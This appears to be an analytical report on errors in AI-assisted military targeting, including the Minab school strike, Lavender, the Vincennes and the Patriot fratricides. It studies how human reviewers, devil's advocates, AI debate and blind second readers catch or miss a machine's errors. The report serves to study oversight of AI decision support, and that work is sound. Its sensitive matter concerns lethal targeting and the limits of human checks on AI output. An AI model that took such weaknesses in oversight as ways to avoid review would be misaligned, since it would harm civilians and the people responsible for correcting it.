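Old imagery only partly explains the error. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, but an image from about 2019 should already have shown the fence and the separate entrance. Either nobody compared the image closely with the entry, or somebody did and saw the naval facility that the entry had led them to expect. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the changes were subtle and that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared older and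 newer images. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, which were much easier to interpret than the imagery.

The software for developing targets also warned senior officers that the intelligence behind the Iranian targets was years old and needed vetting again, three sources told CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that analysts couldn't update everything before the war began. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, commanders approved the targets anyway, and two of the sources attributed this to "expediency".

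An alert like this is easy to ignore if most targets have it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 targets have an age warning, including all 20 buildings that have changed use. A commander who drops every target with a warning avoids 20 wrong strikes but loses 680 correct targets. Twenty minutes should be enough to compare a building with a register of schools, and spending that long on each of the 700 would take about 233 analyst-hours, or 20 twelve-hour shifts. The senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so if the real numbers were similar, the shortage of time was largely a choice.

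It is still unclear whether anyone vetted the school. US doctrine makes vetting optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Either commanders skipped the check designed for this kind of mistake, or the agencies vetted the school and missed a fence, a new entrance and their own analyst's note. According to CNN, the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated information from which US Central Command made the target coordinates. The agency normally takes part in vetting, so its vote might not have been an independent check.

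Reviewers should have had another opportunity to check the target shortly before the strike. Albergotti writes that they would normally look over each target in the last 24 to 48 hours and, if they noticed anything odd, request computer analysis of the satellite images. Nobody has established whether they requested this analysis for the school.

### Human error or trust in Maven?

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said analysts had built the target list over decades and the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. They thought AI was unlikely to have made this error because it can take in far more information than people can and might have found the school with a simple internet search.

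Bloomberg published a different account in September, based on people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes, which summarises it, the Maven Smart System recommended attacking the school on the first day because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists, whose team the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site.

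The two accounts disagree less than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and Maven then apparently passed it on. Software that reads a target database repeats any errors in it, though software that compares recent satellite images might have detected the school. The accounts do conflict over whether AI helped select this target. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence on that point, although they too were anonymous and may have had reasons to blame the software or the people who relied on it.

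Even if Bloomberg is right, overreliance on Maven can't explain why the error existed. The school would have been in the database without Maven, and several earlier reviews had failed to correct the entry. Had it been corrected, the school would probably not have been a target, even with Maven in use. Excessive trust could explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end, particularly if staff assumed that Maven had checked whether its data were current. But commanders reportedly bypassed the software's age warnings, which is hard to describe as trusting machines too much.

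The speed of the campaign made reviewers less likely to catch an error late in the process. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), or roughly 460 a day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also proposed which unit should strike each target and with what weapons. Commanders seem to have used at least some of the time the software saved to strike more targets sooner, though they could have spent it on vetting.

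Most of this account comes from leaks, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026. The investigating officer submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. Cohen reports that by early July commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, so people still choosing targets in Iran may not have known how the mistake happened. Central Command later tightened its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

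### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two older cases come from air defence, where crews have minutes or seconds to identify an approaching aircraft. Nobody nominates a target in advance, but crews still have to decide whether to trust a machine's output.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

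The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. After hearing "F-14", the crew apparently interpreted later information to fit that identification. They anchored on a colleague's report, and trusting the computer more would have helped them.

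The crew's circumstances also contributed to the error. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. US intelligence had warned that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport from which the airliner had taken off. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitude figures on a small screen. Captains in the Gulf also had good reason to fire on weaker evidence after Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors a year earlier on the USS *Stark*, which had not defended itself.

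In 2003 US Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake in Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both men on board. On 2 April the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and another Patriot missile killed the pilot.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery had not loaded the codes for another way of identifying friendly aircraft. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

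That training makes it difficult to call the crew's decision individual bias, because the army that trained them also gave the machine more weight than it deserved. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita draw a similar lesson from comparing the Army, which relied more heavily on Patriot's automation, with the Navy, which kept people more closely involved in Aegis decisions. But the *Vincennes* shows that close human involvement doesn't guarantee a better decision.

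The Patriot crews also faced a severe version of the rare-target problem. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, counted 41,000 coalition sorties during the invasion and only nine engagements with ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real alarms. A crew that always fired would then be wrong in nearly a third of cases, even though the software had correctly identified 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft.

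### Maven in Syria and Somalia

*Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), examines the first years of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. It describes a case from October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Maven's image software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Barakat, a survivor, the people inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

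If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and somebody had to decide that it was a threat. The software could still have contributed to the deaths by drawing attention to the vehicle. It isn't known whether the commander trusted the detection too much, had orders to treat any approaching vehicle as hostile or had no time to find out more.

The study mainly concerns Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. It reports that civilian harm increased after the US began using AI in targeting. The Intercept's edition, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

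The second finding is easier to defend. A rise in harm after December 2017 could have causes other than Maven. In March 2017 President Trump relaxed the rules for US strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes then grew. If a force goes from 20 strikes a year to 60, and one strike in 20 harms civilians, the number of harmful strikes rises from one to three with no change in accuracy.

Comparing harm per strike would remove that effect but not the influence of looser rules. The military also keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, and a comparison of all strikes can hide a large effect in a few of them. Suppose Maven helped with one strike in five and doubled the risk to civilians in those. Harm per strike would rise by only 20 per cent overall, which would be hard to detect among a few dozen strikes. A benefit of the same size would be just as hard to detect, so the lack of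 evidence for an improvement doesn't show that there was none.

The study is still useful for testing broad claims that AI makes war more precise, because the people making those claims have the classified records that could support them. With a list of the strikes that Maven assisted, researchers could compare those strikes with others from the same months under the same rules. Even that comparison might mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the hardest targets.

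### Separating the causes

The cases combine four kinds of cause in different proportions. The table summarises what officers, investigators and journalists have reported about each.

| Case | Individual judgement | Orders and procedures | Missing data | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, Gaza | Some officers trusted the software; how many is unknown | Commanders accepted a known error rate and high civilian deaths | Officers did not have to open the raw intelligence | About 20 seconds per target, partly by choice |
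| Minab | Some staff reportedly trusted Maven too much | Commanders reportedly bypassed age warnings | The 2019 note never reached the target database | A rush to supply targets after weeks of planning |
| *Vincennes* | Crew members misreported correct data | Captains had reason to fire early after the *Stark* | Large displays did not show changes in altitude | Less than four minutes, during a battle |
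| Patriot and Tornado | The crew accepted a wrong classification | Training taught crews to trust the system | No identification signal and a limited picture of the airspace | About one minute |
| Barisha | Unknown | Unknown | Who was in the vehicle | A raid in progress |

The evidence about individual judgement is the weakest, except for the *Vincennes*, where investigators could compare what the computer recorded with what the crew said. In Gaza and Minab, nobody outside the military knows what each reviewer saw, so an approval could reflect bias, obedience or a file with nothing suspicious in it. Orders and databases leave clearer traces, so organisational causes may look more important than they were. Still, the orders reported in Gaza and the bypassed warnings in Iran would have kept even a very good reviewer from catching the errors.

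A different change might have prevented or reduced the harm in each case. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would probably have saved the school in Minab, regardless of who reviewed the target later. More time might have saved the Tornado, but only if the Patriot crew had used it to contact someone with a better picture of the airspace. A display that showed the airliner climbing could have helped the *Vincennes* crew, even though they expected an attack. In Gaza, longer checks could have removed many wrong names from the list, but most of the bystanders in the earlier example would still have died.

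### Why incidents give no detection rate

Outsiders learn about review mostly from the disasters it failed to prevent, because successful rejections usually leave no trace outside the armed force. Suppose that two forces each bomb one school by mistake. Reviewers in the first force have rejected 99 other wrong nominations, and reviewers in the second have rejected one. Outsiders would see one bombed school in each case, although the first force's reviewers detected 99 per cent of wrong nominations and the second's detected 50 per cent.

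Gaza comes closest to providing a detection rate. If Lavender's estimated error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 names were wrong. Calculating the rate would also require the number of those names that officers rejected, which the published accounts don't include. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board counted the sorties, but the record lacks the number of times crews saw a false missile on the screen and held their fire.

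Central Command could learn more than the Minab strike alone shows. If its software kept a record of the age warnings, analysts could use images taken just before the war to recheck every first-day target that carried one, along with a random sample of the others. This would show how many approved targets were wrong and whether the warnings had flagged them, but not how many errors reviewers had caught.

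## Does a duty to find fault improve error detection?

Nobody gave the Gaza or Iran nominations to a second group of reviewers whose job was to object, so the records of those wars can't show whether such a group would have caught more errors. There also appears to be no published trial that compares a duty to find fault with ordinary approval, on target nominations or any similar machine output.

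In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, among which the researchers had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, a d' of about 1.1. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors and 29 per cent of the smallest. The study needed only one more group, told to look for reasons why each rating was wrong, to test whether a duty to find fault improves error detection. The researchers could then have compared how often each group disagreed with planted errors and with correct ratings.

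The experts also rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's ratings were wrong. A duty to find fault might therefore help partly by getting reviewers to act on doubts they already have. That would lower their threshold for rejecting a nomination, so false rejections would rise too.

The other evidence is indirect. The most relevant studies changed the instructions given to people using a machine. Research on devil's advocates in group discussions is less relevant because it usually involves no machine and rarely counts errors.

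### Telling people to verify

The report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 144 students, working alone or in pairs, flew a simulated aircraft with an automated monitoring aid. The aid gave six false directives, such as a message that a gauge was in its red zone when it wasn't. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. Another group also had to verify the directives, and was taught about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, the errors that result and how to prevent them. In the last column of the table, not following a false directive counts as detecting it.

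| Instruction | False directives followed, of 6 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 | 36% |
| You must verify | 3.31 | 45% |
| You must verify, with training about the errors | 2.59 | 57% |

According to the report, the training reduced these errors and an order to verify had no effect on its own. But with about 32 individuals or pairs per group, the study couldn't have detected a modest benefit from the order. The spread of the scores is consistent with the order having any effect from slight harm to about one and a half fewer errors out of six. The spread also suggests that the training's advantage over the order alone is less certain than the report's significance test implies.

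Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which made no detectable difference. The word appeared beside true and false directives alike, so it gave students no reason to check one more carefully than another. Lyell and colleagues write that attempts to counter automation bias, including prompts to verify and training about the bias, have had little success so far.

The experiment counted the false directives students followed and the events they missed, but not the correct directives they ignored. Still, students could tell whether a directive was correct by looking at the right gauge, so more checking should have improved sensitivity. Target reviewers seldom have an instrument that is always accurate, so an order to verify may help them less.

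### Holding people accountable

The study with the most similar task is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Fifty-two students identified targets in simulated combat with the help of an aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among those whom the researchers held accountable.

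The researchers suggest that accountability may reduce the harm done by unreliable automation. But the difference between the aids could also have disappeared because accountability made students with the better aid do worse, which weakens the evidence. Each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 people, assuming equal groups. The total number of errors also can't show whether the accountable students mistook fewer friends for enemies because they looked more carefully or because they became reluctant to call anyone an enemy.

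Results from other settings are mixed. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

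In *Check the box!*, a personnel-selection study by Kupfer and colleagues, telling people they were responsible for the decision also had less effect than informing them that the system could make errors. On the first task, people informed about errors clicked on detailed information about candidates 22 times on average, compared with 15 times for those told they were responsible and 12 times for the control group. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* also reports that stressing responsibility did not help. Together with the flight experiment, this suggests that people may benefit more from learning how a machine fails than from being reminded that they are responsible for its failures.

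Reviewers who are accountable for accuracy have reason to avoid both approving incorrect nominations and rejecting correct ones. A duty to find fault makes them answer mainly for the errors they approve, so they may simply become more willing to reject nominations. If an evaluation counted the extra errors they caught but not the extra correct nominations they rejected, the duty would look effective even if they were no better at telling the two apart.

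### Considering the opposite

Instructions that told people how to doubt a conclusion reduced bias in two studies. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Telling them to be fair did little, but people became less biased when asked to consider whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In 2000, Mussweiler and colleagues found that a suggested price for a car had less influence on experts who first thought of reasons it might be wrong.

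A reviewer who lists reasons to doubt a score of 0.9 may rely on it less. This can help if the system is poorly calibrated, but if it is calibrated and the reviewer has no better evidence, moving away from 0.9 makes the judgement worse.

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and judges the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies to be the most likely. For the warehouse, the explanations might be a weapons store, a food wholesaler and an empty building. The analyst must look for evidence against all three, whereas a reviewer with an adversarial mandate must look only for evidence against the weapons store.

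*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which half of 50 intelligence analysts used the technique and half worked as they liked. They judged which of four tribes a person belonged to and whether he was friendly or hostile, a task quite close to checking someone's affiliation with an armed group. The trained analysts' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others' by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. The training made analysts better at recognising which clues were informative, but it did not make their judgements more accurate.

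The contrast between the groups was weaker than it looks, because 80 per cent of the untrained analysts arranged the evidence in a similar table without being asked. The analysts also already had all the evidence, so the trial couldn't show whether the technique prompts people to look for new evidence, such as a recent photograph.

In another trial that Dhami and colleagues review, 191 law students could gather more evidence about a suspect. Those trained in the technique behaved much like those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups asked more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and thought him less likely to be guilty afterwards. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the table.

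The bias that an adversarial mandate is meant to correct may also be less common among analysts than the mandate's advocates assume. Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts tasks with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, and most did not favour a hypothesis merely because more evidence supported it. They also considered how credible the evidence was. But the task materials stated whether each item was consistent with each hypothesis, which a reviewer of target nominations has to work out.

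The same paper reports that a simpler measure, changing the layout of the evidence, did reduce bias. Among 161 university staff and students, those who saw each hypothesis in a row, alongside the evidence for and against it, were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. Heuer's usual layout, which puts the hypotheses in columns, did not have this effect. A change of layout could help reviewers weigh conflicting evidence without telling them which conclusion to resist.

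### Assigned and sincere opponents

An organisation can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 review in which Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who weren't. This is encouraging, but better judgements on planning problems don't show that reviewers would catch more wrong nominations, and the summary doesn't include a false-rejection rate.

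Stone, Sivitanides and Magro tested two forms of organised disagreement in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, giving 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people develop and debate an opposing position, but they took longer to produce their plans. Because the study compared the two methods with each other, it doesn't show how much either improved on ordinary discussion.

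People who sincerely disagree seem to help more than people assigned to disagree. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Sincere disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. The experiment measured what information people sought, which is a step towards catching errors but doesn't show that they caught any.

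In her experiments, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth similarly found that a sincere minority led people to think of more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the advocate's real opinion matched the role. An earlier experiment found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for their original view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that it is hard to have a real argument with someone who is pretending.

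*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports the result closest to error detection. They gave 135 three-person groups a choice between four job candidates and divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with disagreement did better, even when none of their members had initially preferred the best candidate.

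The experiment's task had a correct answer, so the groups' success was more than livelier discussion, but it came from combining information that different members held. Three reviewers who share one target file have nothing to combine, even if one of them is ordered to object. The Minab case was closer to the experiment, since an analyst had noted in 2019 that the building had changed. A sincere dissenter with access to that note would have been much more useful than an assigned one without it.

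### Machines that argue back

Software can also provide the opposition. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) mentions earlier systems in which a language model argued against an AI's recommendation or searched medical literature for evidence on both sides of it. The best measurements come from experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong. The single adviser resembles a decision-support system arguing for a target, and the second debater acts as a critic.

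Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns a side and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who questioned a single adviser instead, it was effectively unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

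This design controls for the criterion unusually well. One of the two statements was always true, and the researchers swapped the order of the arguments, so a judge couldn't score better just by becoming more suspicious. Any gain in accuracy from debate would therefore reflect a better ability to tell true from false.

The improvement may be small, though. Based on the percentages, probably about 92 people judged debates and about 80 had a single adviser. With groups of that size, the nine-point difference in their final scores could be due to chance, and so could the debate group's lead over a coin toss. Part of the rise may also have come from guessing again, since people who had scored 41 per cent through bad luck would tend to move back towards 50. In another experiment, people who read a debate and then answered a related question ended at 58.4 per cent, which makes a modest real benefit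 more plausible.

People did best when the researchers combined several judges' answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. When panels of similar judges talked, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong, while the reverse happened in diverse panels.

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19. Participants held either mainstream or sceptical views. Their judgements were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and fewer of them abandoned a true belief for a false one. The benefit was larger for those with mainstream views.

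Both debaters in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the critic had no source of its own. A military critic that used the same target database as the nominating software could point out weak reasoning but would miss the database's errors. One that searched business listings might have found the Minab school. The improvement would then come mostly from the listings, and a reviewer who received them without any argument might do just as well.

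Debate experiments also assign the critic the wrong side half the time and give it an equally able opponent. If nine in ten nominations are correct, a critic that always objects would be wrong nine times in ten. A persuasive critic could lead reviewers to reject many correct nominations, particularly if no other system argued against it. Replacing the human judge with software would not be a safe remedy. When AI models were the judges, debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while another's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

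Other attempts to make people more critical of AI have often failed to improve their judgement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a test of three interventions for users of language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not help people rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision. These results are what one would expect if the interventions changed the criterion but not sensitivity.

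A critic can also change how a discussion feels without improving its outcome. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model played devil's advocate in group decisions. In interviews, one junior member reported feeling less isolated because somebody else had also disagreed. Another thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, the group could save energy by deciding without the AI. Junior analysts who hesitate to contradict a commander might value the support, but the interviews don't show that groups made fewer mistakes.

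### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An armed force could protect reviewers from a machine's influence without giving them a duty to find fault, by having them judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least.

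*Beyond AI advice* reanalyses more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, but also 66 per cent of the time when it was right.

If keeping one's answer counts as rejecting the machine's, these figures give a d' of only about 0.4. People who had formed their own view tended to keep it, and were only slightly more likely to do so when the machine was wrong. They caught errors this way, but also rejected many correct answers. This resistance also seems to depend on having good evidence for one's own answer, since participants in the robot experiments also answered first and still gave way in most disagreements.

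In the paper's preferred alternative, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers combined existing judgements in this way and estimated that accuracy would be about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people are given AI advice. The method did better in all ten datasets and needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

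However, the method was worse at catching the machine's errors. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 per cent of disagreements, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice. They also rejected right answers less often, in 29 per cent of disagreements compared with 66 per cent. Their d' was about 0.5, almost the same as that of people who received advice, so the groups differed mostly in their criterion, meaning how readily they rejected the AI's answer. The method was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time and tie-breakers sided with it more often.

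That trade could be a bad one in targeting. The method raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 when the AI was wrong. With 900 correct nominations and 100 wrong ones, reviewers would reject about 94 fewer correct nominations but pass about 12 more errors. A commander who thought passing an error more than eight times as bad as rejecting a correct nomination should prefer the advice. These estimates are rough because the AI in those tasks gave both positive and negative answers, whereas nominating software gives only positive ones.

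Judging first also has a practical problem in target review. Reviewers know that the machine nominated every site in the queue, so they can infer its judgment even when the label is hidden. To prevent this, the force would have to mix in sites that the machine had not nominated. Adding one such site for every nomination would double the work, though it would also help to show how often reviewers reject or accept sites for poor reasons.

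### A blind second reader

A blind second reader reviews a nomination without knowing the first reader's decision. The effect depends on the rule for combining their answers. The table uses the reviewer from the earlier worked example, who rejects 60 of 100 wrong nominations and 90 of 900 correct ones, and assumes that different readers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Wrong nominations rejected | Correct nominations rejected | Files read | d' |
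|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60 | 90 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| One reader, readier to reject | 84 | 270 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Two readers, either can reject | 84 | 171 | 1,850 | 1.9 |
| Two readers, both must reject | 36 | 9 | 1,150 | 2.0 |
| Two readers, and a third if they disagree | 65 | 25 | 2,210 | 2.3 |

Letting either reader reject a nomination catches as many errors as making one reader more suspicious, with 99 fewer correct nominations rejected. It adds 850 readings, since the second reader checks only what the first has passed. If both must reject, they lose fewer correct targets but let through nearly two thirds of the errors. When the machine has nominated everything, the tie-breaking method in *Beyond AI advice* is equivalent to requiring both to reject, which helps explain why it misses more of the machine's errors.

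Real readers would gain less, because the files that fool one reader often fool another, especially if both rely on the same outdated database.

A second reviewer who doesn't judge independently of the first may add nothing. In the flight experiment, pairs of students followed false directives and missed events about as often as students who worked alone. The pairs shared a screen, only the pilot responded to events, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do. *Automation* cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a detection task as people working alone. Each may have relied on the others to pay attention. Having reviewers record separate decisions before any discussion would at least show who had read the file.

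### Extra time

Reviewers told to find fault may take longer, and the extra time, rather than the instruction, could explain any improvement in error detection. In a test reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught more errors when it could check more of the source material. The reviewer, a version of Claude Sonnet, looked for planted errors in AI-written drafts based on company accounts, and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine, which covered every line.

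The paper warns that the test isn't direct evidence about people. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored with repeated lookups, and the accounts contained the answer to every question. But the result with no lookups is consistent with the earlier point about a reviewer who has only a score.

A good reviewer can also choose where to look. With a single lookup, the AI picked the faulty line about twice as often as expected by chance. A person who asks "How could this be wrong?" might likewise check the date of the image instead of rereading the summary. If an adversarial mandate improves sensitivity, this seems the most likely way, because reviewers would spend the same few minutes on more useful evidence. None of the studies on instructions measured this with review time held equal.

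### Ritual dissent, false rejections and delay

People may treat an assigned objection as a formality. If a critic objects to every nomination, his objections carry no information. A critic who objects only to some nominations also loses credibility as he becomes less selective. In the worked example, 60 of the original reviewer's 150 rejections (40 per cent) are justified, but when he becomes readier to reject, only 84 of 354 (24 per cent) are. A commander who finds that about three in four objections are unfounded may start to overrule them all, as commanders reportedly did with the age warnings before Minab.

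It would help to require the critic to name a checkable fact, for example, that the latest image predates a new fence. A force can also look for sincere dissent instead of assigning it. If two readers judge a nomination separately and one rejects it, that reader already believes the objection and can argue for it. The research on groups suggests that this reader would be more useful than a colleague assigned to disagree. This works only if the reader has the authority to hold up the nomination, or can take the case to someone who does. Military red teams, which challenge their own side's plans, face the same problem.

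A duty to find fault also risks false rejections. Dhami and colleagues note an argument that people who concentrate on disproving hypotheses can end up rejecting a true one, and a warning that training against one bias may produce the opposite bias. Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were already more reluctant to approve strikes when the information came from AI. Telling such reviewers to find fault might mostly add to their reluctance.

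A rejection doesn't have to be final, however. Suppose someone with better sources spends 20 minutes checking each of the readier reviewer's 354 objections, and confirms 80 per cent of the justified ones and 5 per cent of the unfounded ones. The force then stops 67 errors and loses about 14 correct targets, whereas with the original reviewer it stops 60 and loses 90. These second checks take 118 hours, while checking all 1,000 nominations this way would take 333. An adversarial mandate could therefore be useful even if it only moved the criterion, as long as the force used the objections to decide which nominations to check further.

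Delay is a weaker objection for targets that stay where they are. *Counting the Bandages* gives the AI reviewer a simple rule: a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm of missing it exceeds the effort of checking. If 2 per cent of nominations are wrong and a 20-minute check would find every error, the check is worthwhile whenever passing an error is worse than losing about 17 hours of an analyst's time. If the check finds only half of the errors, the threshold rises to about 33 hours, which is still plainly less serious than killing a family in the wrong house.

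Reviewers have less time to look for faults when the target may leave or is about to attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and a colleague assigned to challenge the software's classification would have used some of it. In such cases the fault-finding has to happen earlier, for instance by testing which friendly aircraft the software misclassifies as missiles and telling crews about those errors.

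## How has adversarial review been used in targeting, and how could it be tested?

The clearest official call for an adversarial reviewer followed a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, including seven children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for his review of the strike. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), he found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. His full report is classified, but he described its findings to reporters.

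### The Kabul strike

CBS News reports that the strike team had intelligence about an attack involving a Toyota Corolla and followed one for eight hours. Its driver was an aid worker, but confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, led the team to see his activities as hostile. These findings concern how people read video and intelligence rather than a machine's nominations, but someone reviewing such nominations could make the same mistake.

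Suppose the chance that this was the right car was initially one in 20. If an aid worker is as likely as an attacker to stop at a building or load a bag, the team learns nothing from seeing the driver do so, and the chance stays at one in 20 however often he does it. But if the team treats each such act as twice as likely to come from an attacker, five of them raise its estimate to 63 per cent. A challenger can correct this mistake without new information by asking how often an innocent driver would do the same thing.

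Said recommended that crews carrying out self-defence strikes at short notice work alongside a "red team", whose job is to question the crew's conclusions. According to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he imagined someone in the strike cell pointing out that activity that looked hostile "could also be very benign". In his published remarks, this person argues with the crew but has no power to stop the strike.

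A challenger would also work under the team's time limit. Said told reporters that he had had weeks to study data that the team had to digest in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. A challenger would have had eight hours to question how the team was interpreting the driver's day, but only two minutes to notice the child.

### Red teams on paper

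A year later the Pentagon extended the idea to the whole targeting process. The fifth objective of the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) is to reduce misidentification of targets, including misidentification caused by cognitive bias. Under this objective, the commands that run US operations were to develop the red-team procedures. The department called red teaming "an independent function" that is continuous and sometimes a deliberate step. Under its proposed definition, a red team may act as a devil's advocate, but its normal role is to support plans, operations and intelligence. Staff were also to receive training on bias before deploying, and the Army was to set up a school for red teams.

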